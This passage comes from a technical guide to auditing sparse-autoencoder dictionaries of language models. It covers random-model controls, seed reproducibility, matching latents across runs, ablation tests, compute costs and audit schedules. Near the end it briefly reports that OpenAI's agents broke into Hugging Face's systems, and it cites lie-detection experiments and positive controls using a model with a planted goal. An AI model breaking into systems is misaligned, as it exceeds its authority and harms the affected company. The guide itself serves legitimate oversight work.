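Two dictionaries can have the same average score even if one contains many latents that matter and the other contains none. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds. Latents that reappeared in nearly every dictionary mattered much more for reconstruction and for the model's predictions than those that reappeared in almost none. This result and the high-entropy latents in Heap and colleagues' trained models support the reply that individual latents can be real even when a control matches the average score.

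A developer's best examples are not reliable evidence of a dictionary's quality. Korznikov and colleagues searched the top-scoring latents in their partly frozen dictionaries and also found convincing descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". To judge a developer's best examples, an auditor should search the control equally hard for its best examples and test whether raters can tell the two sets apart.

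### Scores that can't show a difference

A tie also means little if any dictionary would get about the same score. In Korznikov and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder dictionary failed completely, explaining 0% of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, every dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on editing. Ties on editing in these two settings are therefore almost no evidence. At layer 12 of Gemma, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, so the test could distinguish dictionaries there.

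Explained variance was the most sensitive measure. The fully trained dictionary was significantly better than a frozen version in all 30 comparisons, compared with 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Chanin also found that reconstruction error separated dictionaries more cleanly than any of the benchmark scores. Unfortunately, reconstruction is also the weakest evidence of whether latents have a meaning.

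The reply that the interpretability scores are too coarse is only partly convincing. The gap of 0.03 comes from a single run with 200 latents per dictionary, but it could well be real, since it is larger than the 0.016 difference that Chanin found reliable for a similar test on another dictionary. The test was also easy because the silent texts were random rather than on related subjects, so a harder test might have widened the gap.

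### Reporting the margin

The auditor should report the margin over the control, with its uncertainty, next to every raw score. If the trained dictionary has mean score m₁ and standard deviation s₁ over n₁ seeds, and the control has m₂, s₂ and n₂, the interval is

(m₁ − m₂) ± t × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where t depends on the number of runs. For probing with the frozen decoder at layer 12 of Gemma, the margin is 0.721 − 0.692 = 0.029. With only three seeds each, t is about 3.1 and the 95% interval runs from −0.025 to 0.083. The data are compatible with no advantage, but also with an advantage nearly three times as large as the one observed, so "not significantly different" doesn't mean "equal". With ten seeds each and the same standard deviations, the interval would be roughly 0.01 to 0.05.

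It also helps to report how much of the score above chance the control achieves, because readers can't tell this from "72% accuracy" alone. Here, the control achieves (0.692 − 0.5)/(0.721 − 0.5), or 87%.

A high score for interpretability, probing or editing doesn't show that the dictionary found concepts the model learned if a suitable control does about as well and the interval is narrow enough to exclude a meaningful advantage over the control. The score itself may still be correct. The random-model control can also weaken claims about what a model represents. For the guilt latent, the auditor could pick the best guilt detector from a random model's dictionary and run it on the same test set. If it did as well on the paraphrases as the developer's latent, the test would not show that the model had learned anything about guilt.

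The check does little to confirm or refute claims about what a named latent does. A latent that detects coffee on held-out texts is a coffee detector even if its decoder direction is random, and a steering effect that beats matched controls still counts as an effect. A large margin over the random baseline also doesn't prove that any particular label is right, because the margin is an average over many latents.

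## Retraining the dictionary and matching latents across runs

A latent can detect guilt on new texts, and change the model's behaviour when used for steering, without being a distinct unit of the model. Dictionary training starts from random weights and ends at one of many solutions that rebuild the activations about equally well. If the developer had started from different random weights, the dictionary might have had no guilt latent, or three narrower ones. To check whether the latent depends on the starting weights, the auditor retrains the dictionary from different ones and looks for the same latent.

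This matters most for claims about the model, such as "the model has a single internal feature for guilt". The narrower claim that one particular latent detects guilt can be true even if no other training run produces that latent.

### What to hold fixed and what to vary

The auditor should change one thing at a time:

1. **Seed.** The starting weights change. The texts and their order, the layer, the number of latents, the sparsity, the length of training and the code all stay the same.
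2. **Data.** The auditor uses new texts of the same kind, then a different amount of text.
3. **Width.** The auditor trains a dictionary with more or fewer latents.

The seed comparison is the baseline for the other two. If dictionaries trained on the same data with different seeds share 60% of their latents, and changing both the seed and the data lowers that to 55%, the new data account for only about five percentage points of the mismatch.

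Many training programs use one seed for both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing the seed changes both. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, avoided this by giving every run the same data in the same order. They also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed. Comparing two of those dictionaries therefore doesn't test dependence on the seed, and two runs with the same starting weights may resemble each other for that reason alone.

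### Matching two dictionaries

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 9,463 in one run has no special connection to latent 9,463 in another. The usual way to pair them compares their decoder directions:

1. Scale every decoder direction to length one.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of latents, one from each dictionary. This is the sum of the products of their entries.
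3. Give each latent in the first dictionary a different partner in the second, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian method finds this assignment without trying every possibility.
4. Count a pair as shared if its similarity is at least 0.7.

Suppose the first dictionary has latents A1 to A3, the second has B1 to B3, and their similarities are as follows:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
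|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The best of the six possible assignments pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2, for a total similarity of 0.95 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.95. Two of the three pairs reach 0.7, so the dictionaries share 67% of their latents. The average similarity is 0.65.

Nearest-neighbour matching skips the third step and pairs each latent with its most similar counterpart, even if that counterpart already has a match. It pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. All three latents then reach 0.7, so the shared figure rises to 100% and the average similarity to 0.83. The higher shared figure hides that the second dictionary has only one latent where the first has two. It also depends on which dictionary the comparison starts from. If it starts from the second, B3's most similar counterpart is A3 at 0.40, so only two of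 the three latents have a match.

On real dictionaries, the two methods usually agree. Gerasimov and colleagues found about 98% overlap between the sets of latents that the two methods matched. Nearest-neighbour matching is also much easier to run on large dictionaries, because the auditor can process one batch of latents at a time. The auditor should still state which method they used, and use one-to-one matching on at least a sample to confirm that the choice makes little difference.

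The similarity threshold for counting a latent as shared matters more, because two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 overlap in only 0.7² = 49% of their squared length, so a "shared" latent can still differ a good deal from its partner. Raising the threshold can only lower the number of shared latents, so an auditor should report that number at several thresholds. The auditor should also keep the sign of the similarity, since two latents with opposite decoder directions have opposite effects on the model.

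### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule. They matched encoder weights as well as decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two dictionaries for one layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of them. When they trained nine such dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%.

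Many of the unshared latents had convincing descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. Its assigned partner had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. Shared latents scored better on average, but a good score for one latent is weak evidence that it would recur.

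Gerasimov and colleagues took each latent in one of the 96 GPT-2 dictionaries mentioned in the previous section and counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of them. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and about 10% in at most 5%, with relatively few in the middle. These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's, perhaps because the model and layer were different, the dictionaries were half as wide, and the matching rule ignored the encoder.

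An auditor will rarely have 96 dictionaries. One or two retrainings are usually enough to estimate the shared percentage, since thousands of latents contribute to it, but they are far too few to judge a single latent. A latent that recurs in 75% of runs has a 25% chance of being absent from any one of them. If the auditor retrains five times and never finds a particular latent, its recurrence rate could still be as high as 45%, because a latent with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of being absent from all five runs. Likewise, finding it all five times only shows that the rate is probably above 55%.

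A latent's description gives some indication of whether it will recur. Among well-described latents, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of the unstable ones and 11% of descriptions of the stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart 88% of the time from the descriptions alone. A latent for words starting with "Tor" is therefore less likely to recur than one for the phrase "so as to".

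Matching latents across runs can also reveal a problem that automated interpretation misses. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but descriptions of latents could still get high detection scores. If most of a developer's latents recur, that is evidence of structure that this kind of random control lacks.

### Training choices that change the figure

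The developer's recipe has a large effect on how many latents recur. Gerasimov and colleagues compared TopK dictionaries with ReLU dictionaries that penalise activity, at a little over 60 active latents per token. Only 0.3% of the ReLU latents were unstable, compared with 9.8% of the TopK latents, but the ReLU dictionaries also explained less variance (83% versus 89%). Like Paulo and Belrose, they found that allowing more active latents reduced stability and that longer training increased it. Even so, about 8% of the TopK latents remained unstable after 10 billion tokens.

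More data can also help long after the usual scores have stopped improving. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. These are the results for one BatchTopK design on Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder matchings agree on a partner | Both similarities also reach 0.7 |
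|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

At 25 million tokens, loss recovered was already very close to the reference, yet only about one latent in six passed the strict test. Matching scores therefore don't show an auditor that two dictionaries contain the same latents. Agreement on a latent's partner doesn't show that the two latents are the same either. In one such pair, from a ReLU dictionary, the first latent responded to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

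Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. If the runs shared a seed, the percentages in the table may overstate how well an independent run would reproduce the latents.

The same paper proves that two dictionaries will converge as the amount of data grows, but only if the training objective has a single best set of latents, apart from their order, and training finds it. The results across seeds suggest that at least one of these conditions fails in practice.

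A developer can also raise recurrence by penalizing large weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M and compared three seeds. The share of live latents that passed the strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%.

Most of that improvement came from having fewer latents. The penalty killed about 90% of them, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 alive in one dictionary. The number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a better dictionary size, but they didn't train a small dictionary without the penalty to check.

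Steering success also rose with the penalty, from 6.3% to 13.0% of attempts. However, they steered only with latents that had a valid description. All 300 latents sampled without the penalty had one, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it did. If the other 115 had been included and had all failed, the success rate with the penalty would have been 8%.

These differences are a reason to retrain with the developer's exact recipe. A more stable recipe would answer a question about a different dictionary.

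### Why the most important latents may not recur

In some models, the latents whose ablation does the most damage almost never recur in another run. Developers often select latents by this measure, reasonably assuming that the model depends on them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that about 47 of the 50 most important latents in a GPT-2 dictionary had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

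The cause is the same enormous activations, mostly at the start of a text, that distort explained variance. They can make up to 99.9% of the variance lie along a single direction. A TopK dictionary limits how many latents are active but not how strongly, so it can rebuild that direction in many equally good ways. Suppose the huge component is (12, 0, 0):

- One run might rebuild it as 10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10 × (0.6, −0.8, 0).
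- Another might use 10 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 10 × (0.6, 0, −0.8).

Both reconstructions are exact, but no latent in the first run has a similarity above 0.36 with any latent in the second. Removing one latent from the first run leaves (6, −8, 0), which halves the huge component and adds a large error in the second entry, which was zero. In the paper's experiments on four models, this added error alone reproduced 88–100% of the average damage. These latents look important because removing one upsets a cancellation, which may have nothing to do with a concept.

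A penalty on activity removes most of this freedom. A single latent pointing along (1, 0, 0) needs a value of 12, whereas the pairs above need values that add up to 20. Adding such a penalty to the GPT-2 dictionary raised the shared portion of its top 50 latents from 6% to 95%. ReLU dictionaries, which already have this penalty, shared 95–100% of their top 50 in all eight models tested. The Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction was weaker, did not have this problem under any design.

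This seems to contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that stable latents matter more for the model's predictions. But they compared large random groups of stable and unstable latents, while the effect here comes from about the top-ranked 1% of the dictionary. Across all latents, importance and recurrence had a weak positive correlation.

An auditor can fix the ranking without retraining anything by finding the direction in which the activations vary most and excluding every latent whose squared cosine similarity with it is 0.01 or more. This removed less than 4% of live latents, and 78–96% of the new top 50 then recurred across runs. In GPT-2, ablating one of the new top 50 raised the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for one of the original top 50. If a developer has published a list of unusually influential latents, those on the corrected list may therefore be much less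 influential.

### Comparing what matched latents do

Two latents can have the same decoder direction and still be active on different texts. The auditor should therefore run both dictionaries on the same held-out texts and compare three things:

- c, the cosine similarity of the decoder directions
- ρ, the cosine similarity of the two latents' activation values, listed token by token
- r, the size of the second latent's list of values divided by the size of the first's

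If the decoder directions have length one, the squared difference between what the two latents add to the rebuilt activations, as a share of what the first one adds, is

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* uses this formula and counts an error of 0.25 or less as a pass. If c and ρ are both 0.9 and r is 1, the error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38, so the pair fails despite its high similarities. The lowest possible error for a given c is 1 − c², so a pair can pass only if its decoder similarity is at least about 0.87, which is much stricter than the usual threshold of 0.7.

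To compare effects on the model, the auditor ablates the first latent, restores it, and then ablates its partner. If δ is the first change in the model's output and δ′ the second, then

output error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums cover all the test inputs. For a language model, the output could be the scores of all possible next tokens. A partner whose ablation has an effect in the same direction but half as large gets an error of exactly 0.25.

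The paper applies this test to dictionaries for two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings. The pass rates were 12%, 41% and 70%. In the 12% setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder similarities both above 0.7 still failed. An auditor who relied on those similarities would have misjudged the effect of ablation for about four in ten of these pairs.

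The test is hard to pass by chance. No pairs passed when the second dictionary had random decoder directions or when the researcher shuffled the partners among trained latents.

The layer error predicted the outcome well, with wrong predictions for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It also takes far less computation because the later layers don't need to run. But one pair had a layer error of 0.18 and an output error of 0.45, and the mismatch persisted on new images. The auditor can screen all the pairs with the layer error and run the ablation test only on latents that a claim depends on.

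Nobody knows yet whether similar rates hold for language models. The rates varied so much between the three settings that an auditor would have to measure them on the developer's dictionary anyway.

### When a latent has no match

An unmatched latent may be an artifact, a direction that one training run happened to learn and that has no special role in the model. Or the other dictionary may contain the same information but divide it differently among its latents. To tell these two cases apart, the auditor has to compare more than one latent at a time.

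Every latent in a set can fail to match even when the two sets span the same space. Suppose three latents in the first dictionary have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three in the second have (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). No pair has a similarity above 0.67, so all three fail at the 0.7 threshold. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, which might be a small part of an activation space with thousands of dimensions.

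To look for this in real dictionaries, the auditor collects the decoder directions of the unmatched latents in each run. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the r-dimensional subspace that best fits the directions from run A. The auditor then measures how much of run B's directions lies inside it:

captured share = ‖P_A X_B‖² / ‖X_B‖²

The columns of X_B are the unmatched directions from run B, P_A projects them onto run A's subspace, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In the example, the captured share is 100%.

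Gerasimov and colleagues found that a subspace fitted to the unstable latents of one GPT-2 dictionary captured those of another almost as well as the ones it was fitted to. They conclude that the runs mostly find different directions within a shared region. They reproduced this with artificial activations built from 80 unrestricted directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the unrestricted directions almost every time, but each of the confined ones recurred in only about a quarter of runs, even though the dictionaries recovered a common subspace for them.

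The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than it sounds because the shared region is large. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents occupied about 59–65% of the 768 dimensions. On average, a random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures r/d of any set of directions, so a random subspace of that size would capture about 60%. The auditor should use a small r and report the captured share next to r/d. Gerasimov and colleagues also say their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

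A more demanding test is whether a combination of latents in the second dictionary can replace the missing one. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tries two ways to build this combination. Greedy selection picks up to eight latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that brings the group's combined contribution closest to the original latent's. Ridge regression, a fitting method that discourages large weights, uses a weighted sum of every latent in the second dictionary. Neither helped much. Each of the three settings had between 544 and 2,048 pairs with weak geometric matches, and ridge regression rescued at most 11 of them in any setting.

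Two dictionaries can cover the same region of activation space even if neither splits the other's latents into smaller ones. If a small group of latents in the second dictionary reproduces a latent's activity and ablation effect on texts not used to choose the group, the auditor can say that the second dictionary divides the information differently. A matching subspace alone is not enough to support that conclusion. If neither the group nor the subspace matches, the latent is probably specific to one run.

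Even then, the latent may be a good detector of its concept. The failed match counts against the claim that the model treats the concept as a single unit, or that the dictionary lists the units the model uses.

### Searching a second dictionary for one named feature

For a claim about one latent, such as the guilt latent, the auditor doesn't need to match whole dictionaries. It is enough to search a second dictionary for anything that behaves the same way:

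1. Run both dictionaries on a set of selection texts that includes many examples of guilt.
2. List the 20 latents in the second dictionary with the most similar decoder directions and the 20 with the most similar activation values.
3. Use greedy selection to build a group of up to eight latents from this list.
4. Test the best single latent and the group on separate texts, using the precision and recall measured for the original latent and the ablation comparison above.
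5. Repeat the search in a dictionary with random decoder directions, as a control for lucky matches.

The second dictionary may already exist. Anthropic trained three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, so an auditor could take the Golden Gate Bridge latent from the largest and look for it in the other two. The three differ in width, so a failed search wouldn't show whether the width or the seed was responsible. Finding the latent would be better evidence than a match between dictionaries of equal width, because it would have appeared despite the difference in width.

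Suppose the second dictionary has three narrower latents, for lying, stealing and breaking promises, in place of the original general guilt latent. If the three together are active on the same held-out texts as the original latent and have the same effect when ablated, the auditor can confirm that the information is also present in the second run. The developer should then stop describing guilt as a single feature of the model.

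The second dictionary is also useful when the developer's argument depends on a latent staying inactive. The auditor can check the matching latent or group of latents on the same transcript. If the match is active where the original was inactive, the developer can't treat the original's inactivity as evidence until someone explains the difference.

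## What each check costs and in what order to run them

Most of the checks need only a few hours of computing, but retraining can take thousands. For the other checks, the main work is writing test texts and rating latents, which people have to do, so an auditor with a deadline has to decide which results are worth that time.

### Counting operations

A language model with N weights performs about 2N arithmetic operations per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. This estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which add little on short texts. A dictionary encoder with m latents has dm weights for activations of size d, so it performs about 2dm operations per token.

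Suppose the model has 70 billion weights, d is 8,192 and the dictionary has 1 million latents.

- The model performs 2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token.
- The encoder performs 2 × 8,192 × 1 million = 1.6 × 10¹⁰, about a ninth as many.
- Over 10 million tokens, the two together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁸.

If a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole pass takes about 65 minutes on one GPU. The auditor would probably use two or more GPUs for a shorter time, because the model's weights fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

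The auditor can use one pass for several checks. If 100 latents are active per token and each takes 8 bytes to record, the results fit in an 8-gigabyte file. The auditor can use that file to calculate L0, list the live latents and pick the texts for the random sample.

Retraining takes far more compute. Training takes about six operations per weight per token instead of two, because it also involves computing how to change each weight. The encoder and decoder together have 2dm weights, so training them takes 12dm, or about 9.8 × 10¹⁰, operations per token. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of the Gemma Scope dictionaries on 8 billion tokens. For that many tokens, the example needs about 780 GPU-hours to compute the activations and 550 to train the dictionary, or about 1,300 in total. If the dictionary is trained on activations from a layer halfway through the model, the auditor can skip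 the later layers, which reduces the total to about 940.

A second training run is cheaper if the auditor keeps the activations, which take up about 260 terabytes at 32 bits per number. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once. Five retrainings take about 3,500 GPU-hours from stored activations, compared with 6,600 if the auditor recomputes the activations each time. Comparing every decoder direction in one dictionary with every decoder direction in another takes only 2dm² operations, or 41 seconds.

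The encoder of a very large dictionary can take more compute than the model. With 34 million latents, the number in Anthropic's largest dictionary, the encoder performs 5.6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, four times as many as the model. The pass over 10 million tokens then takes nearly five hours, and one retraining takes about 19,000 GPU-hours.

Testing a single named latent avoids most of this computation. In a ReLU dictionary, the value of one latent depends only on its own row of the encoder, so computing it takes 2 × 8,192 operations per token, however large the dictionary is. This saving doesn't apply to a TopK dictionary, because the auditor has to compare all the latents to know which ones stay active.

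### Published running times and prices

Karvonen and colleagues timed SAEBench on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, using dictionaries with about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. The full set of benchmarks took 110 minutes per dictionary, after 152 minutes of setup that later dictionaries can reuse. The basic scores for sparsity and reconstruction took nine minutes, and the RAVEL benchmark took 45. Larger models take longer. On two larger GPUs, Wang and colleagues needed 54 minutes to run six of the benchmarks on Gemma-2-2B and 138 minutes on Gemma-2-9B.

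Training takes much longer than evaluation, even at a small scale. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training a language-model dictionary on one GPU took 24 hours and evaluating it took ten minutes. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new training method, reports using about one GPU-hour to evaluate each dictionary and 300 GPU-hours for all its training experiments.

For automated interpretation, Paulo and colleagues estimated prices per 100,000 latents, with 100 texts for each latent. These are the equivalent costs for a sample of 323 latents at their 2024 prices:

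| Method | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $2 | $18 |
| Fuzzing | $2 | $20 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $12 | $102 |
| Simulation, token by token | $60 | $708 |

An auditor who follows the earlier advice would run both detection and fuzzing with 200 texts per latent and nine independent draws of texts. That costs about $73 with Llama and $680 with Claude. Running detection once on all 12 million live latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary would cost about $71,000 with Llama, which is a good reason to sample the latents.

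Costs also depend on the pipeline. EleutherAI, the research group behind these methods, separately estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with prior methods. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) estimates that detection costs $58 per 100,000 latents, a tenth of Paulo and colleagues' estimate, using a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text.

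Most auditors cannot train a complete suite of dictionaries, but they usually need dictionaries for only one layer. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute for Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind (2024) equates this to about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data for the successor, Gemma Scope 2.

### Staff time

Timings for human work are hard to find, so the following figures are assumptions that an auditor should replace after a short trial:

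- **Rating latents.** At five minutes per latent, two raters need 54 hours for 323 latents or 17 hours for 100.
- **Testing a named feature.** Writing 400 texts at three minutes each takes 20 hours. Two people then need about seven hours to label them at half a minute each.
- **Steering.** Writing 400 prompts takes another 20 hours, and two people need seven hours to check 200 of the judge's scores.

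The 27 hours for one named feature cost $2,700 at an assumed $100 per hour. Retraining the million-latent dictionary once costs a similar amount, about $4,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Retraining the 34-million-latent dictionary once would cost about $58,000. Getting enough GPUs, the training data and working code may be harder than covering the cost.

### Likelihood ratios

A check is decisive for a claim if the claim is much more likely to pass when it is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this:

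likelihood ratio = P(pass if the claim is true)/P(pass if the claim is false)

Multiplying the odds before the check by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. For a failure, the auditor uses the two probabilities of failing instead. Suppose an auditor starts out 50% confident in a claim and can run either of two checks, with invented pass rates:

| | Passes if true | Passes if false | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
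|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check A | 0.98 | 0.90 | 52% | 17% |
| Check B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 89% | 18% |

A pass on check A has a likelihood ratio of only 1.09, so it barely changes the auditor's confidence. A failure is as informative as a failure on check B, but it happens only 6% of the time. Many checks that take little work are like A. The auditor can reproduce the scores of almost any developer that supplies the right files, whatever its latents mean, but a mismatch casts doubt on everything that follows.

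Such a check should still come first. If it takes ten staff hours, fails in 6% of audits, and each failure would otherwise waste 300 hours of later work, it saves an average of 18 hours of later work per audit, nearly twice the time it takes.

A check's likelihood ratio also depends on the claim being tested. Recomputing explained variance settles whether it is 65%, but has a ratio of 1 for the claim that a latent's label is right, because the formula doesn't use labels. Finding the guilt latent in five retrained dictionaries is strong evidence that it isn't an accident of one training run, but much weaker evidence that the label "guilt" is right, because a mislabelled latent can recur too.

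The auditor should therefore name the claim next to every result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends this for tests of models' capabilities and safeguards, along with reporting the budget and the checks on the result's validity. The budget matters for dictionaries too, because an adversarial search that finds no counterexample in ten rounds might find one if it ran longer.

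A high score can have a low likelihood ratio if there is an easy way to get it. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries. The runs covered 500 random GPT-2 latents. The site had trimmed most of the active texts so that the strongest activation was in the middle. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was highlighted reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and silent texts) of 0.979. The language models that read the description reached 0.838.

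Chen had to reconstruct which tokens the site had highlighted. When he assumed random positions in the silent texts instead, the rule scored 0.880, and its advantage could have been chance. He also found no clear sign that the language models used this shortcut. Still, an auditor can't interpret a fuzzing score without knowing what such a rule would score on the same texts.

Scoring the same latents with shuffled descriptions is another inexpensive test. On ordinary text cut at random points, the predictions of Chen's main scorer correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it was given the right descriptions and at 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. Adding this control to the sample of 323 latents raises the scoring cost from $73 to about $147.

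An auditor can multiply the likelihood ratios of two checks only if their errors are independent. Passing two independent checks like B would raise the auditor's confidence from 50% to 98%. If the second check repeats the first on the same texts, confidence stays at 89%. Passing both detection and fuzzing with the same texts and scorer would put confidence somewhere between 89% and 98%.

### All the checks compared

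The GPU-hours below are for the model with 70 billion weights and a dictionary with a million latents. The staff hours are based on the assumptions above or on similar guesses.

| Check | Access needed | GPU-hours | Staff hours | Claim tested | Meaning of a pass | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm files and weights | Weights, hashes, replies from the deployed system | Under 1 | 4 | These are the files behind the claim | Later results apply to the right model | Wrong files, or a difference in software |
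| Recompute scores | Weights, dictionary, code, evaluation texts | 3 | 6 | L0, explained variance and loss are as reported | The numbers are right, but the labels may not be | Settings differ, or the report is wrong |
| Score a random sample | Activations, dictionary, labels | 1, plus $147 for scoring | 54 | Most latents are interpretable and correctly labelled | The typical label fits, but a particular one may not | The published examples are not typical |
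| Test a named feature | Activations, encoder, label | 2 | 27 per feature | The latent detects the concept | The label holds for the kinds of text tested | The label is wrong, too broad or too narrow |
| Run positive controls | Activations, encoder, ideally a model with a planted goal | Under 1 | 15 | An inactive latent means the concept is absent | Inactivity is evidence in similar cases | Inactivity is weak evidence |
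| Steer with matched controls | Permission to change activations, decoder | 7 | 27 per feature | Raising the latent causes the behaviour | The direction can cause it | No specific effect at the strengths tried |
| Ablate on natural inputs | Permission to change activations, decoder | Under 1 | 10 per feature | The model uses the latent | The model relied on it in these texts | Unsupported, though other latents may compensate |
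| Compare with random controls | Weights, training code and texts | 60–120 | 20 | Scores reflect what the model learned | The score is higher than a random control's | The score is not evidence of learned concepts |
| Retrain and match | Weights, training code and data | 1,300 for one run, 3,500 for five | 80 | The latent doesn't depend on the starting weights | The latent recurs | Other runs divide the information differently, or lack it |

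The steering estimate covers 200 prompts with 300-token replies under 24 conditions: the named latent, 20 control latents, a difference-of-means vector, a plain instruction and no steering. Models generate text more slowly than they read it, so the estimate assumes a tenth of the usual speed. Testing one steering strength then takes about 1.4 GPU-hours, and testing five takes about seven.

For the random controls, the auditor trains smaller dictionaries with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens. Computing the activations takes 49 GPU-hours and training each dictionary takes about two, so three ordinary and three partly random dictionaries take about 60 GPU-hours, including the activations. A model with random weights needs its own activations, which brings the total to about 120.

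### What outside investigators have managed in six days

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation was by three researchers, who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. At eight hours a day, they had 144 staff hours. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

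The investigators' budget is a realistic guide to what an auditor might get, though they did not test any claims about dictionaries. That budget would cover the first four checks in the table for one named feature and leave about 50 hours for follow-up questions and writing, but it would not be enough to steer and ablate several features.

Goyal and colleagues measured how far more data or compute can make up for an auditor having less access to a model's internals. They trained small neural networks, as stand-ins for auditors, to estimate a classifier's bias between two groups, detect when a developer had swapped a model's answer for another, and detect lies by language models. None of these tasks involved a dictionary, and they measured compute by the size of the auditor's network, not in GPU-hours.

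More data and compute helped most with measuring bias, while access to the model's hidden layers helped most with the other two tasks. On lie detection, where guessing would score 0.5, the networks averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

A dictionary audit can make fewer of these trades because it needs activations. However, the results suggest that an auditor with access to the right layer may gain little from access to all the others. They also show that narrow test sets can mislead. With full access and the most data, the lie detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on other kinds, and more training data often lowered the second score. An auditor with spare time should probably write new kinds of test text before adding more of the same.

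### Schedules for two days, two weeks and three months

These schedules assume two auditors who each work eight hours a day and have all the access they need before they begin. The numbers are staff hours.

| Work | Two days | Two weeks | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files, weights and scores | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tests of named features | 10 (one feature, 100 texts) | 54 (two features) | 270 (ten features) |
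| Random sample, two raters | 8 (50 latents) | 17 (100 latents) | 54 (323 latents) |
| Steering and ablation | None | 37 (one feature) | 370 (ten features) |
| Random controls | None | 20 | 60 |
| Retraining | None | None | 80 |
| Follow-up and writing | 4 | 22 | 196 |
| Total | 32 | 160 | 1,040 |

In a two-day audit, one auditor confirms the files and recomputes the scores on the first day while the other writes the test set. If they can't explain a mismatch in the scores by the end of that day, they should stop and report it.

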